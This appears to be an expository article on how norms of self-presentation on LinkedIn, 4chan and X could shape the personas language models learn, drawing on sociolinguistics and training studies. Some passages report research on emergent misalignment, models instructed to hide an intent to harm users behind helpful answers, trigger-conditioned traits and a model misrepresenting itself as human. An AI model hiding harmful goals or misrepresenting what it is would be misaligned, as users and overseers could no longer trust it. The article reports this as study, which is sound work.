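# How platform norms of self-presentation shape the personas language models learn

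## What a platform persona is and how a language model could learn one

A platform persona is the character that people tend to take on when they write for a particular website, such as the upbeat professional of LinkedIn or the contemptuous anonymous poster of the message board 4chan. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn language from huge collections of text, some of which comes from sites like these. How this text affects a model is not obvious. Training on LinkedIn posts might make a model more cheerful in everything it writes, or it might only teach the model what LinkedIn posts are like, so that the cheer appears only when someone asks for one.

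### Self-presentation, register, venue and persona

Suppose a woman named Dana gets a job as a data analyst at a hospital. On LinkedIn, under her full name, she writes: "Thrilled to announce that I'm joining St Anne's as Senior Data Analyst! So grateful to everyone who believed in me." On an anonymous board she writes: "got the hospital job. pay is mediocre and the database is older than I am. still beats retail." On X (formerly Twitter) she writes: "a hospital has decided to let me touch its data. thoughts and prayers." These posts are caricatures, and we would need to measure how real posts differ between platforms. Still, most readers could match each post to its site.

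Dana is managing the impression her words give an audience, which sociologists call *self-presentation*. Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) treated ordinary social life as a kind of theatre. It distinguished the expression a person *gives*, which is the information in their words, from the expression they *give off*, which is whatever else others take as a sign of what that person is like. Dana gives the same news in all three places, but she gives off gratitude in one, weariness in another and self-mockery in the third.

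All of this can be sincere, and Dana may well be thrilled. Goffman allowed for calculated performances, but he pointed out that people often express themselves in a certain way because the tradition of their group calls for it, with no particular effect in mind. He also noted that observers who know nothing about a stranger rely on the setting, since they assume that only certain kinds of people turn up there. A language model has to do roughly the reverse and infer the setting from the words.

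A *register* is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, the words and structures common in it, and the reasons they suit that situation. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other. By the same reasoning, a LinkedIn announcement is full of thanks and job titles because colleagues and recruiters will read it under the writer's real name. Biber and Conrad distinguish register from *genre*, which concerns the conventional structure of a whole text and whose markers may occur only once, often at the beginning or end. "Thrilled to announce" is therefore strictly a genre marker. The distinction matters a little because an opening formula is very easy to copy without copying anything else.

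A *venue* is the site or community someone writes for, including its audience, rules and rewards. One venue can have several registers; on LinkedIn, for example, a job advert reads very differently from Dana's post.

A *persona* here is a stable pattern of tone, attitudes and traits that a text displays. Sociolinguists define it more strongly, as a social type that emerges from repeated choices of expression. *Back in Style* (2026), a paper on simulating users with language models, adopts their account. When a speaker repeatedly takes the same position towards the topic and the listener, the repetition forms a style, and that style constitutes the persona. This account lets us ask whether a model's text displays a persona without first deciding whether the model has a personality. On this view, one post by Dana is not enough for a persona, but a hundred of her posts might be, and so might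 one post each from a hundred strangers who all follow the same norms.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every *token*, a word or piece of a word). In *pretraining*, the first and longest phase of training on text, developers run the model over web pages, books, code and forum threads and adjust its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The *pretraining mixture* is the share of this data that comes from each source. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which only continues documents. If a document ends with a question, the model may answer it or add four more questions, because some documents are lists of questions.

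*Continued pretraining* is further next-word training on new raw text. It is the natural way to find out how a venue affects a model, because researchers can train an existing model on posts from X and compare it with the original. In *post-training*, developers use example answers, human preferences or rewards for good results to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A model's *default persona* is the one it shows when nothing in the prompt points to a venue or character. A *venue cue* is anything in the prompt that signals a venue, such as a web address, a stock phrase or a few earlier posts.

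### Why predicting words rewards inferring the venue

Training text often carries no label for its venue, but the venue has a large effect on which words come next. The best available prediction therefore averages over the venues that the text might come from:

p(next word | context) = Σᵥ p(v | context) × p(next word | context, v)

Here v runs over venues. The first factor is the probability that the text comes from venue v, given everything written so far, and the second is the probability of the next word if it does. Bayes' rule gives the first factor by multiplying each venue's share of the training text by the probability that a text from that venue would contain the words so far, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

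The following numbers are invented. Say LinkedIn makes up 5% of a model's training text, forums 15% and everything else 80%, and the context so far is the phrase "thrilled to announce".

| Venue | Prior share | Likelihood of the phrase | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.71 |
| Forums | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.000015 | 0.01 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.28 |

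The three-word phrase raises the probability that the text comes from LinkedIn from 5% to 71%. The phrase is forty times as likely on LinkedIn as in the "other" category, which outweighs the prior odds of sixteen to one in favor of "other". A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 99%.

Suppose the next sentence opens with "Grateful" 10% of the time on LinkedIn, 0.1% of the time on forums and 1% of the time elsewhere. The formula gives that opening a probability of about 1.3% with the prior shares and about 7.4% after "thrilled to announce". Training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true next word. A model that makes this adjustment therefore scores better on LinkedIn text than one that doesn't, so training favours the adjustment.

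Nobody programs this sum into a network, but networks can learn to weigh unlabelled sources roughly as the formula prescribes. Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested this in *Learning Source Structure* using artificial data, for which they could compute the ideal prediction exactly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on symbol sequences drawn in equal parts from three families of random sources, without revealing which family had produced each sequence. After four symbols, two-layer networks fell short of the ideal by about 0.02 bits per prediction. Four-layer networks reduced the shortfall to 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits in two runs.

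Feder and Urbanke also tested the network on sequences that didn't fit the family it had learned, which they made by scrambling the symbols' labels. The network kept predicting as if the old labels applied. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was still 2.309 bits per prediction higher than that of a predictor that knew the true source, almost the same excess as the ideal Bayesian predictor for the old family (2.299). If language models behave the same way, they will predict text from an unfamiliar site as if it came from some blend of familiar ones.

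That is a big "if", because these sequences are much simpler than a Reddit thread. Each symbol depends directly only on the one before it. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) gets closer to real language, with experiments showing that language models trained on next-word prediction also learn the mix of topics in a document. It explains this using a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which implies that when the order of items doesn't matter, predicting the next item amounts to Bayesian inference about the hidden source of them all. Order matters a lot in language, but less for topic than for grammar. Tone is probably like topic, since shuffling the sentences of a sour post leaves it sour. Theorists have also started to assume a hidden source from the outset. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models each document as generated by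 drawing a hidden context and then drawing words to suit it.

### What the formula predicts without a venue cue

If the prompt contains no cue, the venue weights fall back to the prior shares, so LinkedIn gets 5%. It is tempting to read this as a faint LinkedIn tint over everything the model writes. The formula predicts something else. As soon as the first few words happen to favour one venue, the weights sharpen and the rest of the text follows suit, so about one text in twenty comes out as a full LinkedIn post and the others show no trace of it. (The relevant share for an empty prompt is the share of documents, not of words. LinkedIn posts are short, so they supply more beginnings than their word count suggests.)

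Base models behave roughly like this. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, took two base models with known pretraining mixtures, prompted each with a single random token, collected 2,048 texts from each and had a classifier sort the texts by source. The proportions were close to the true mixture for most sources. The main error was confusing two collections of web pages, one of which is a subset of the other. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), the share of web text in models' free generations correlated with its share in their pretraining data at 0.917, while the correlation was weakest for books. These categories are coarse. Only one of Mansour and Heckel's seven sources resembles an online community: Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their result therefore supports the formula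 for the difference between code and encyclopedia articles, but doesn't test it for the difference between LinkedIn and Reddit.

When Mansour and Heckel gave post-trained chat models a single token, the models instead replied with something like "Hello, how can I help you?" Post-training had replaced a random draw from many sources with one persona. But it doesn't make all models alike. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used minimal, topic-neutral prompts and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Meta's Llama models most often produced literary text (9.1%), and when their output became repetitive, it sometimes contained links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Those links appear to come from social media in the training data, though they don't show that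 the models learned a persona from it.

The formula also treats each venue's voice as separate, whereas a network stores all of them in the same set of numbers. Continued pretraining on LinkedIn posts could raise LinkedIn's weight, which the formula covers. In the invented example, raising the share from 5% to 50% would make half of the uncued texts LinkedIn posts and leave the rest as they were. But the training could also make the model's forum posts and news reports more upbeat, which the formula doesn't cover.

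### The persona selection model

The most developed theory of how such spillover might work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the same observation about prediction, but treat the writer as the hidden variable instead of the venue. They argue that to continue a forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. Pretraining thus produces a large repertoire of personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for a general audience, adds that the refinement happens roughly within the space of existing personas. Marks and colleagues don't claim the general idea as their own, since several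 writers had put it forward in 2022 and 2023.

If the theory is right, training a model on a piece of text shifts its Assistant towards the sort of person who would write that text. The best evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful examples. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests go on to express a wish to harm people. The broad effect disappears, however, if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, so it is hard to explain the difference by the code alone. But the likely author differs, since someone who adds security flaws to a program unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who does so on request is just following instructions.

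*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that an assistant absorbed traits from characters who resembled it, even though the study's training data consisted only of third-person stories about humans, with no assistant in them. In one case, the friendly, helpful characters talked about crows when a certain trigger came up. LinkedIn posts are also about people other than the assistant, and a friendly, helpful professional closely resembles an assistant, so a model may absorb traits from those posts in the same way.

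Other evidence is more anecdotal. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. A model could plausibly learn to present itself this way from human writing, and it is hard to imagine a developer rewarding it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines models' internals and finds that directions corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training.

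*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, October 2026) uses almost the same arithmetic as the table above. Amram told a post-trained model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful and honest, then removed every answer that showed a visible trace of this. He had the corresponding base model compute how likely each remaining answer was under two descriptions of the assistant, one secretly harmful and one neutral, and added up the differences over thirty answers. The total separated the secretly harmful model from an uninstructed one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct questioning failed, with GPT-4.1 scoring 0.48 and the model that had written the answers scoring 0.36. The base model already linked a described character to faint habits of wording that the prompted classifiers missed. But the method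 scored 0.52, barely better than chance, when the outputs were number sequences and the task was to tell a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI system's behaviour. The views they describe range from the model being a neutral simulator, like an operating system on which the character runs, to it being an alien agent that wears the character as a mask. They also warn that features which survive from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would bias the evidence in the theory's favour.

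They reject as too strong the idea that post-training only reweights hypotheses about who is writing, partly because of an experiment with a coin flip. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if the coin came up heads and a task it dislikes if tails, and they stopped the text just before the result, so the model was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the set-up, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits gain weight in everything the model writes. The leakage has limits, though. Given a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the metadata of a programming notebook, as a base model might. This matters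 for platform personas because it shows that a trait can spread beyond the context in which training put it, but doesn't always do so.

A more basic objection is that heavy post-training may move a model away from the personas it learned in pretraining. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online essay, accepts that training on example answers works like choosing among characters: if Larry is rude and Alice is helpful, the examples make Larry less likely without erasing him. But it warns against assuming that reinforcement learning, which rewards results, works the same way. Another essay, *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave later. One commenter on that essay suggested that reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards the model's cleverest attempts,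 which are cleverer than most human writing. The parts of the network that are good at predicting people would therefore contribute little to those attempts and lose influence to new parts. Another commenter replied that the same rewards also strengthen human traits such as diligence, and that new problem-solving skill has no personality of its own.

Neither side of the exchange tested its argument empirically. Going by intuition, Marks and colleagues had not found that their theory predicted assistants' behavior any less well after developers scaled up post-training in 2025, but they expect one of the main arguments for the theory to weaken as the scaling continues.

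A platform's effect on a base model may not be an upper limit, because post-training can strengthen the effect as well as dilute it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments that put a desired persona into the training data from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the resulting model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference well within chance. Most of the gap opened only after post-training that tied the assistant to that persona. A base model that looks unaffected by a platform may therefore still have learned something from it that later training can bring out.

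### Three possible outcomes

If one copy of a model is given continued pretraining on a large collection of LinkedIn posts and another is not, comparing the two could produce any of three results, or a mixture of them.

The platform may change the model's default persona, so that the retrained copy is more upbeat than the original even when asked for a soup recipe or an opinion on a business plan, with no mention of LinkedIn. This could happen because the model has become more likely to write LinkedIn posts, or because LinkedIn's tone has spread to its other kinds of writing. In the first case, some answers would be outright LinkedIn posts, while in the second, all of them would be slightly more upbeat.

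Alternatively, the venue's persona may appear only after a venue cue. In that case, the two copies answer plain questions the same way, but the retrained one writes like a regular LinkedIn user when the prompt contains a LinkedIn address or a phrase such as "thrilled to announce". Any large model can do some of this without extra training, so researchers need to test the original copy with the same cue before attributing the persona to the posts.

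A model may instead pick up only surface style, such as hashtags, one-sentence paragraphs and stock openings. This is a serious possibility because much of what marks a text's source is superficial. Mansour and Heckel's classifier could tell two general web datasets apart 87.4% of the time, but accuracy fell to 66.0%, against 50% for guessing, after another model rewrote the texts and removed most of the formatting. Similarly, Amram's method could tell an owl-loving model's answers from an eagle-loving model's, but not after he also told both models not to mention their animal.

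This last outcome is hard to define because sociolinguists count a recurring style as a persona. One workable way to distinguish it is to look at choices that don't depend on wording alone, such as which option a model picks on a personality questionnaire, whether it gets facts right, and whether it tells a user that their business plan is bad.

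## How people present themselves on LinkedIn, anonymous boards and microblogs

We need to know what LinkedIn's persona is before we can ask whether a model has absorbed it. The data support some of the familiar stereotypes about platforms and undercut the rest. Those stereotypes are that people boast cheerfully on LinkedIn, abuse and contradict each other on 4chan, and get angry on X.

A stereotype about a platform can be accurate for two reasons. LinkedIn posts might sound calm because people write more calmly there, or because calm people are more drawn to LinkedIn. A model trained on the posts would learn both effects together, but only the first comes from the platform's norms. The cleanest way to separate them is to compare what the same people write on different sites.

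### Writing for an audience

One leading explanation of why people change how they talk is *audience design*, which the linguist Allan Bell developed after studying radio news in New Zealand. Two stations shared newsreaders and studios, but one was national, with a higher-status audience, and the other served a local community. Bell recorded four newsreaders on both stations and counted how often they softened a "t" between vowels so that "writer" sounded like "rider", which sounds informal and American in New Zealand. All four changed considerably from one station to the other. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell argues that only the audience can plausibly explain this, since the institution, the studio and the mix of news were the same.

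William Labov's older account is that people speak more formally when they pay more attention to their speech. On that view, LinkedIn prose would be formal because people edit it carefully, whoever reads it. In *Language style as audience design* (1984), Bell reanalysed the main experiment behind this idea, in which a man sometimes wore headphones playing noise, so that he couldn't hear himself, and sometimes faced away from the interviewer. For the "th" in words like "thing", facing away cut his use of the standard pronunciation by 24 percentage points without the noise and by 9 with it. The noise cut it by 10 points when he faced the interviewer and raised it by 5 when he faced away. For the "th" in "them", however, the noise had the larger effect. These results come from one speaker, so they can't settle the matter, and Bell accepts that attention plays some part.

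Bell also proposed that people draw their styles from the range they hear around them, and that one person's style normally varies less than styles differ between social groups. If websites work the same way, the styles of LinkedIn's and 4chan's users may differ more than any one person's style changes between the two sites.

The linguist Nikolas Coupland has objected that audience design gives too much weight to the audience and too little to speakers' creativity, and Bell partly agrees. Bell's theory does cover borrowing the voice of an absent group, which he calls *referee design*. If Dana wrote on X that she was "thrilled to announce" she had finished the biscuits, she would be borrowing LinkedIn's voice to mock it. Text from X may therefore contain LinkedIn's phrases used mockingly rather than sincerely.

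On a social network, the readers of a single post may include a boss, a cousin and several thousand strangers, and the writer can't adopt a different manner for each. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, call this *context collapse*. They asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their tweets and received 226 responses from 181 people. Some pictured friends, fans, or an ideal reader much like themselves. Others said they tweeted only for themselves, apparently because writing for an audience struck them as fake. The sample wasn't representative, so it doesn't show how common each answer is, but it does show that people on one site can have quite different audiences in mind.

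Other features of a platform probably matter in large part because they change who reads a post and what those readers can do about it. A real name lets an employer find the post. A post that stays online for years can reach people the writer hasn't met yet. Ranking affects how many people see it, and likes and replies show the writer what readers liked.

### The same people on different sites

*Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (Zhong, Chang and colleagues, 2017) started with 116,998 people who had linked to their other accounts from About.me, a site for personal profile pages. Following Goffman, it treated profile text as what a person "gives" and the photo as what the person "gives off". About 90% of LinkedIn photos were portraits of one person, against less than 60% on Facebook and Instagram. Sunglasses appeared in 2.1% of LinkedIn photos and 7.3% of Facebook ones. People also smiled more on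 LinkedIn, according to a face-analysis program.

Zhong and colleagues then trained a classifier to pick out each site's self-descriptions from the rest. It scored 0.847 for LinkedIn and 0.681 for Twitter (chance is again 0.5), so LinkedIn's norms seem to be easier to recognise in writing. But the classifier counted groups of related words, and LinkedIn profiles mention projects and experience while Instagram profiles mention food and travel, so it may have detected subject matter more than tone. *#mytweet via Instagram* (2015) compared the same people's profiles on six networks and likewise found that most described themselves very differently on each.

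People write a profile once and then mostly leave it alone. In *VIKI*, Treves, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) looked at posts instead. They took 100 software developers who linked to both LinkedIn and X from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and had Google's Gemini model rate each person's posts on the *Big Five* personality traits, which include neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood. Gemini rated each person ten times on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

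| Trait | LinkedIn | X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.20 | 4.03 | −0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.33 | 3.89 | −0.44 |
| Extraversion | 3.63 | 3.98 | +0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 4.08 | 4.08 | 0.00 |
| Neuroticism | 1.79 | 2.91 | +1.12 |

The same developers came across as much more neurotic and somewhat less conscientious on X than on LinkedIn. Their apparent agreeableness was exactly the same on both, which doesn't fit the idea that people are nicer on LinkedIn than on X.

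On a separate set of posts by people with known personality scores, Gemini's scores were off by between 0.7 and 1.1 points on average, depending on the trait. Random errors largely cancel out over 100 people, so the gap in neuroticism is unlikely to be noise, but it could reflect a consistent bias. Gemini might, for example, score any professional announcement as emotionally stable, or identify a post as coming from LinkedIn and score it according to the stereotype. For our purposes, the scores need to match the personality the text displays, because that is what a model learns from, even if it differs from the developers' true personalities.

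Treves and colleagues also report that 78% of the developers changed by at least one point on at least one trait. This is weak evidence, because the errors are large and each person had five chances to reach that threshold. The result for offensive language is weaker still. Ten percent of the developers had at least one post on X that an automatic detector rated as offensive, and none had one on LinkedIn. But the researchers had about 12,000 posts from X and fewer than 1,000 from LinkedIn. If each of those ten developers had a single offensive post, and such posts were equally common on both sites, we would expect about 0.8 on LinkedIn and a roughly 40% chance of finding none.

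*Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) found that people shared more content and opinions on Facebook, while their text messages contained more confirmations and conversational back-and-forth. Demographics couldn't explain the difference, since the same people wrote both. Yet language-based models produced similar estimates of users' mental health from either source, which is a reason not to exaggerate how much changing platforms affects people. This result is hard to reconcile with a large jump in neuroticism between LinkedIn and X, unless the audience explains the jump. Friends probably read both the Facebook posts and the texts, whereas recruiters read LinkedIn.

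### LinkedIn

In *Beyond Self-Promotion*, Wyrich and Bogner (2024) found 98 LinkedIn posts about papers from two leading software engineering conferences and sorted them by main aim. Only 11 were mainly about the poster's own achievements or organisation, such as winning an award or getting a paper accepted, although people often complain that everyone on LinkedIn is congratulating themselves. Another 54 drew attention to a paper, 22 described its results, and 11 discussed the results in more depth. In 39% of cases, the person posting hadn't written the paper.

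Wyrich and Bogner treat a post about a paper's results as also including some self-promotion, but they count it only under results. About 60 of the 98 posts were written by people discussing their own papers, so self-promotion as a secondary aim could be far more common than 11%. The search also missed most of the posts people joke about on LinkedIn, because a post had to mention a specific research paper to qualify. Dana's post about a new job would have been excluded. Wyrich and Bogner ran the search in August 2023, so the sample offers little evidence about the AI-written posts now on the site.

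The responses to these posts suggest one way LinkedIn might encourage a pleasant tone. Every post received at least one reaction, with a median of 20.5, but nearly half received no comments from anyone except the poster or the paper's authors. The reactions that Wyrich and Bogner list are "like", "celebrate", "support", "love", "insightful" and "funny". Disagreeing takes more effort, because it requires writing a comment that colleagues may see. A writer who judges posts by their reactions will therefore see much more approval than criticism. The study didn't test whether this changes what people write.

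The evidence for cheerfulness on LinkedIn is weak. People smile more in their LinkedIn photos, and the developers' posts scored low on neuroticism, but a low score means that someone seems calm, not necessarily enthusiastic. Extraversion is closer to enthusiasm, and the developers scored lower on it on LinkedIn than on X. These results fit a composed professional better than the gushing one in Dana's post.

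### Anonymous boards

In *4chan and /b/*, Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues collected 5.6 million posts from 4chan's "random" board, /b/, over two weeks in 2010. More than 90% appeared under the default name "Anonymous". By comparison, an earlier study found that 18.6% of comments on the technology site Slashdot were anonymous. The board had no accounts, and anyone could post under a name that someone else had just used.

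Threads on the board also lasted a median of only 3.9 minutes before newer threads and replies pushed them off the end and they were permanently deleted. Forty-three percent of threads got no replies. A reply usually moved a thread back to the top, so a poster who wanted an audience had to provoke a response quickly.

The best-known theory of how anonymity affects people is the psychologist John Suler's *online disinhibition effect*, which holds that people say things online that they would hold back in person. Posters on /b/ could be fairly sure that nothing they said there would affect their lives offline. Bernstein and colleagues describe plenty of racist, sexist and homophobic language on the board, but disinhibition can also lead people to confide in others. About 10% of the opening posts the researchers classified asked for advice or recommendations, and some of the requests were quite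 intimate. One poster asked what to do about liking a girl who had just broken up with her boyfriend.

The rival *social identity account* predicts that people conform more when they are anonymous, because they think of themselves less as individuals and more as members of the group. Bernstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Tanis and Postmes in which groups with identifiable members felt more personal but were less cohesive overall. The anonymous board /b/ had norms to follow, and regulars used slang to show that they belonged. They told newcomers who got it wrong to "LURK MOAR", meaning to read for longer before posting, and dared them to type a symbol made of three triangles, which came out crooked for anyone who copied it. Bernstein and colleagues regard the offensive language as part of the group's identity. On the social identity account, a newcomer might use slurs to fit in, much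 as a new LinkedIn user might thank an "amazing team".

If anonymity only removes restraint, posts on /b/ should be unrestrained but written in many different voices. If it strengthens conformity, the posts should share a voice, which a model could more easily learn as a single persona. The constant deletion of posts may also have encouraged a shared voice, because a joke lasted on /b/ only if people saved it and posted it again. But Bernstein and colleagues had no real-name version of the board for comparison and didn't follow its users elsewhere, so they can't separate the effects of disinhibition, conformity and the tastes of people who choose 4chan from their data.

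The evidence from this one board in 2010 supports a persona that is crude, playful and sometimes confiding, but it leaves open whether that persona is contrarian. Of 598 opening posts, 28% set a theme for others to join in with, 19% shared something to enjoy or criticise, and only 8% called for discussion or debate. Most disagreement would occur in the replies, which the researchers didn't classify. Insults are a poor measure of disagreement, since people can insult each other out of habit while agreeing. If the social identity account is right, the posters may even be conformists who look contrarian only to outsiders.

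### Twitter and X

Bragging is easier to find on Twitter than stereotypes suggest. In *Who is bragging more online?*, Jin, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier over 1.03 million original tweets by 2,685 American users. They defined bragging broadly as any statement likely to make others view the speaker positively, such as saying one is impressed by one's own French after a semester of lessons. On average, the classifier labelled 11.1% of a user's tweets as bragging. Women, younger people and people with more education, higher incomes or more followers bragged more.

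This figure isn't directly comparable with the 11 self-promoting posts out of 98 on LinkedIn, because Jin and colleagues counted any brag in any original tweet, while Wyrich and Bogner classified posts about research by their main aim. The Twitter figure is also probably too high. When Jin and colleagues checked 100 tweets by hand, they found that the classifier was more prone to false alarms than to misses, often because it mistook gratitude or general good cheer for bragging. It would presumably be even less accurate on LinkedIn, where people often combine all three in one post.

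Over the ten years of data, bragging gradually declined within the same group of users. Jin and colleagues suggest that people may have shifted their attention to other platforms. Another possible explanation is aging, since older people in the sample bragged less.

How well Twitter fits its angry stereotype depends a lot on whether we mean what people write or what the platform shows its readers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted which tweets a user would engage with, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. A furious reply counted as engagement too. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each user, along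 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which were which.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Re-ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility. However, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

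The ranked feed therefore made Twitter look angrier than the accounts a user followed actually were. People who judge Twitter by that feed will overestimate how angrily its users write, and a model trained only on popular posts could inherit the same distortion. The chronological feed isn't a perfect baseline, because the algorithm also influences whom people follow. Milli and colleagues also didn't test whether users learn to write angrier tweets when angry tweets get more attention. If they do, the long-run effect on the text would be larger than these figures imply.

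A more recent study, reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), found that X's algorithm still put engagement first and served more ragebait to people who said they were Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

A small number of very active users may add to the distortion. Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) compared a feed that gave less prominence to "super-posters" and likely toxic posts with engagement-based and chronological feeds. This feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. A feed can show readers less from super-posters, but a dataset that includes every public post will still contain far more text from them than from everyone else.

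### Differences within a platform

Twitter users also adjust their style from one tweet to the next. An @-mention addresses a particular person, while a hashtag makes a tweet easier for strangers to find. According to the survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), tweets with @-mentions contain more non-standard words and tweets with hashtags contain fewer, as audience design would predict.

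*Tuiteamos o pongamos un tuit?* (2021) found much the same in Spanish, where a speaker can often choose between a single verb (*tuitear*, "to tweet") and a less formal phrase (*poner un tuit*, "to put up a tweet"). For native Spanish verbs, people chose the formal option more often in tweets with hashtags and less often in tweets with @-mentions. These effects were small, but they occurred within a single site, under the same rules.

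People also write differently depending on the group they are writing to. *User characterization for online social networks* (2016) describes an analysis of 75 million messages from 189,000 Twitter users, which grouped the users by who talked to whom. People chose different words, and even different word endings, when they wrote to members of their own group. The differences were highly statistically significant, but with that many messages, even tiny differences would be.

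Reddit allows a more direct test because it consists of thousands of separate communities. *All Who Wander* (2015) took posts by the same user in two communities, removed the vocabulary specific to each topic, and compared what was left with the typical language of both communities. This matched posts to communities better than a coin flip, which would not happen if people had one fixed style. People were therefore changing how they wrote as well as what they wrote about.

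Newcomers can pick up these norms without anyone stating them. *Computational Sociolinguistics* mentions a study of the travel site TripAdvisor in which reviewers adapted their style to the preceding reviews.

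## Personality scores of models trained on forums, office email and books

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining eleven copies of Meta's base model Llama-3-8B, each on a different mix of text, and then gave every copy the same personality test. They trained each copy on about 68.6 million tokens, the size of their smallest source, a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg.

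Three of the mixes contained forum text. One combined Stack Exchange with GitHub, and another combined GitHub with Hacker News, a forum about technology and start-ups. The third combined both forums with internal emails from the energy company Enron. These emails are the closest thing in the experiment to LinkedIn posts, since employees wrote them under their own names, though to colleagues rather than the public. None of the mixes included LinkedIn, X or 4chan. No model learned from a forum alone, because the mixes weren't designed to isolate a venue. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to suggest sources that would suit a character, such as a "Technical Communicator" or a "Business Advisor".

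### The test and the scores

The test was the Machine Personality Inventory, introduced in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) and built from questionnaires for people. Each of its roughly 1,000 items gives the model a statement about itself, such as "You feel comfortable around people", and five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". For this statement, the first option earns 5 points for extraversion and the last earns 1. The scoring is reversed for statements that count against a trait. A model's score for a trait is its average across that trait's items, and 3 is neutral.

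| Trait | Starting model | Stack Exchange, GitHub | Hacker News, GitHub | Enron email, both forums | Books | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.12 | 3.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 3.10 | 3.16 | 3.03 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.88 | 3.11 | 3.08 | 3.03 | 3.02 |
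| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.82 | 2.87 | 2.99 | 2.75 | 2.92 |

(The last column is a calculation from the published scores.)

The model trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub scored lower than the starting model on every trait, with the largest drop in extraversion. The model trained on Hacker News and GitHub had the same drop in extraversion but a slight rise in agreeableness. The model trained on office email lost the most openness, and its agreeableness barely changed. Only one of the three models with forum text showed evidence that forums make models disagreeable.

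### How much of this is noise?

Wang and colleagues report the standard deviation of each model's answers, so we can estimate how far a score might move by chance if the test had used other items of the same kind. The following calculation is not in their paper, and it assumes that the 1,000 items divide evenly into 200 per trait. The standard error of the difference between two models is then

√((s₁² + s₂²) / 200)

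where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For extraversion in the Stack Exchange and GitHub model, these are 1.32 and 1.18, which gives a standard error of about 0.125. The drop of 0.42 is 3.4 times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The drop of 0.19 in agreeableness is only 1.5 standard errors, which is the sort of difference that chance produces fairly often. The table contains twenty changes from the starting model. Seven of them exceed two standard errors, and we would expect about one to do so by chance. The extra training did change how the models answered.

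But it's much less clear that the *kind* of text mattered. The eleven models' extraversion scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and sampling error alone would produce about 0.09. For agreeableness, both figures are about 0.09. So on the two traits most relevant to the stereotype of the curt forum user, the models differ by about as much as we would expect if they all had the same true score.

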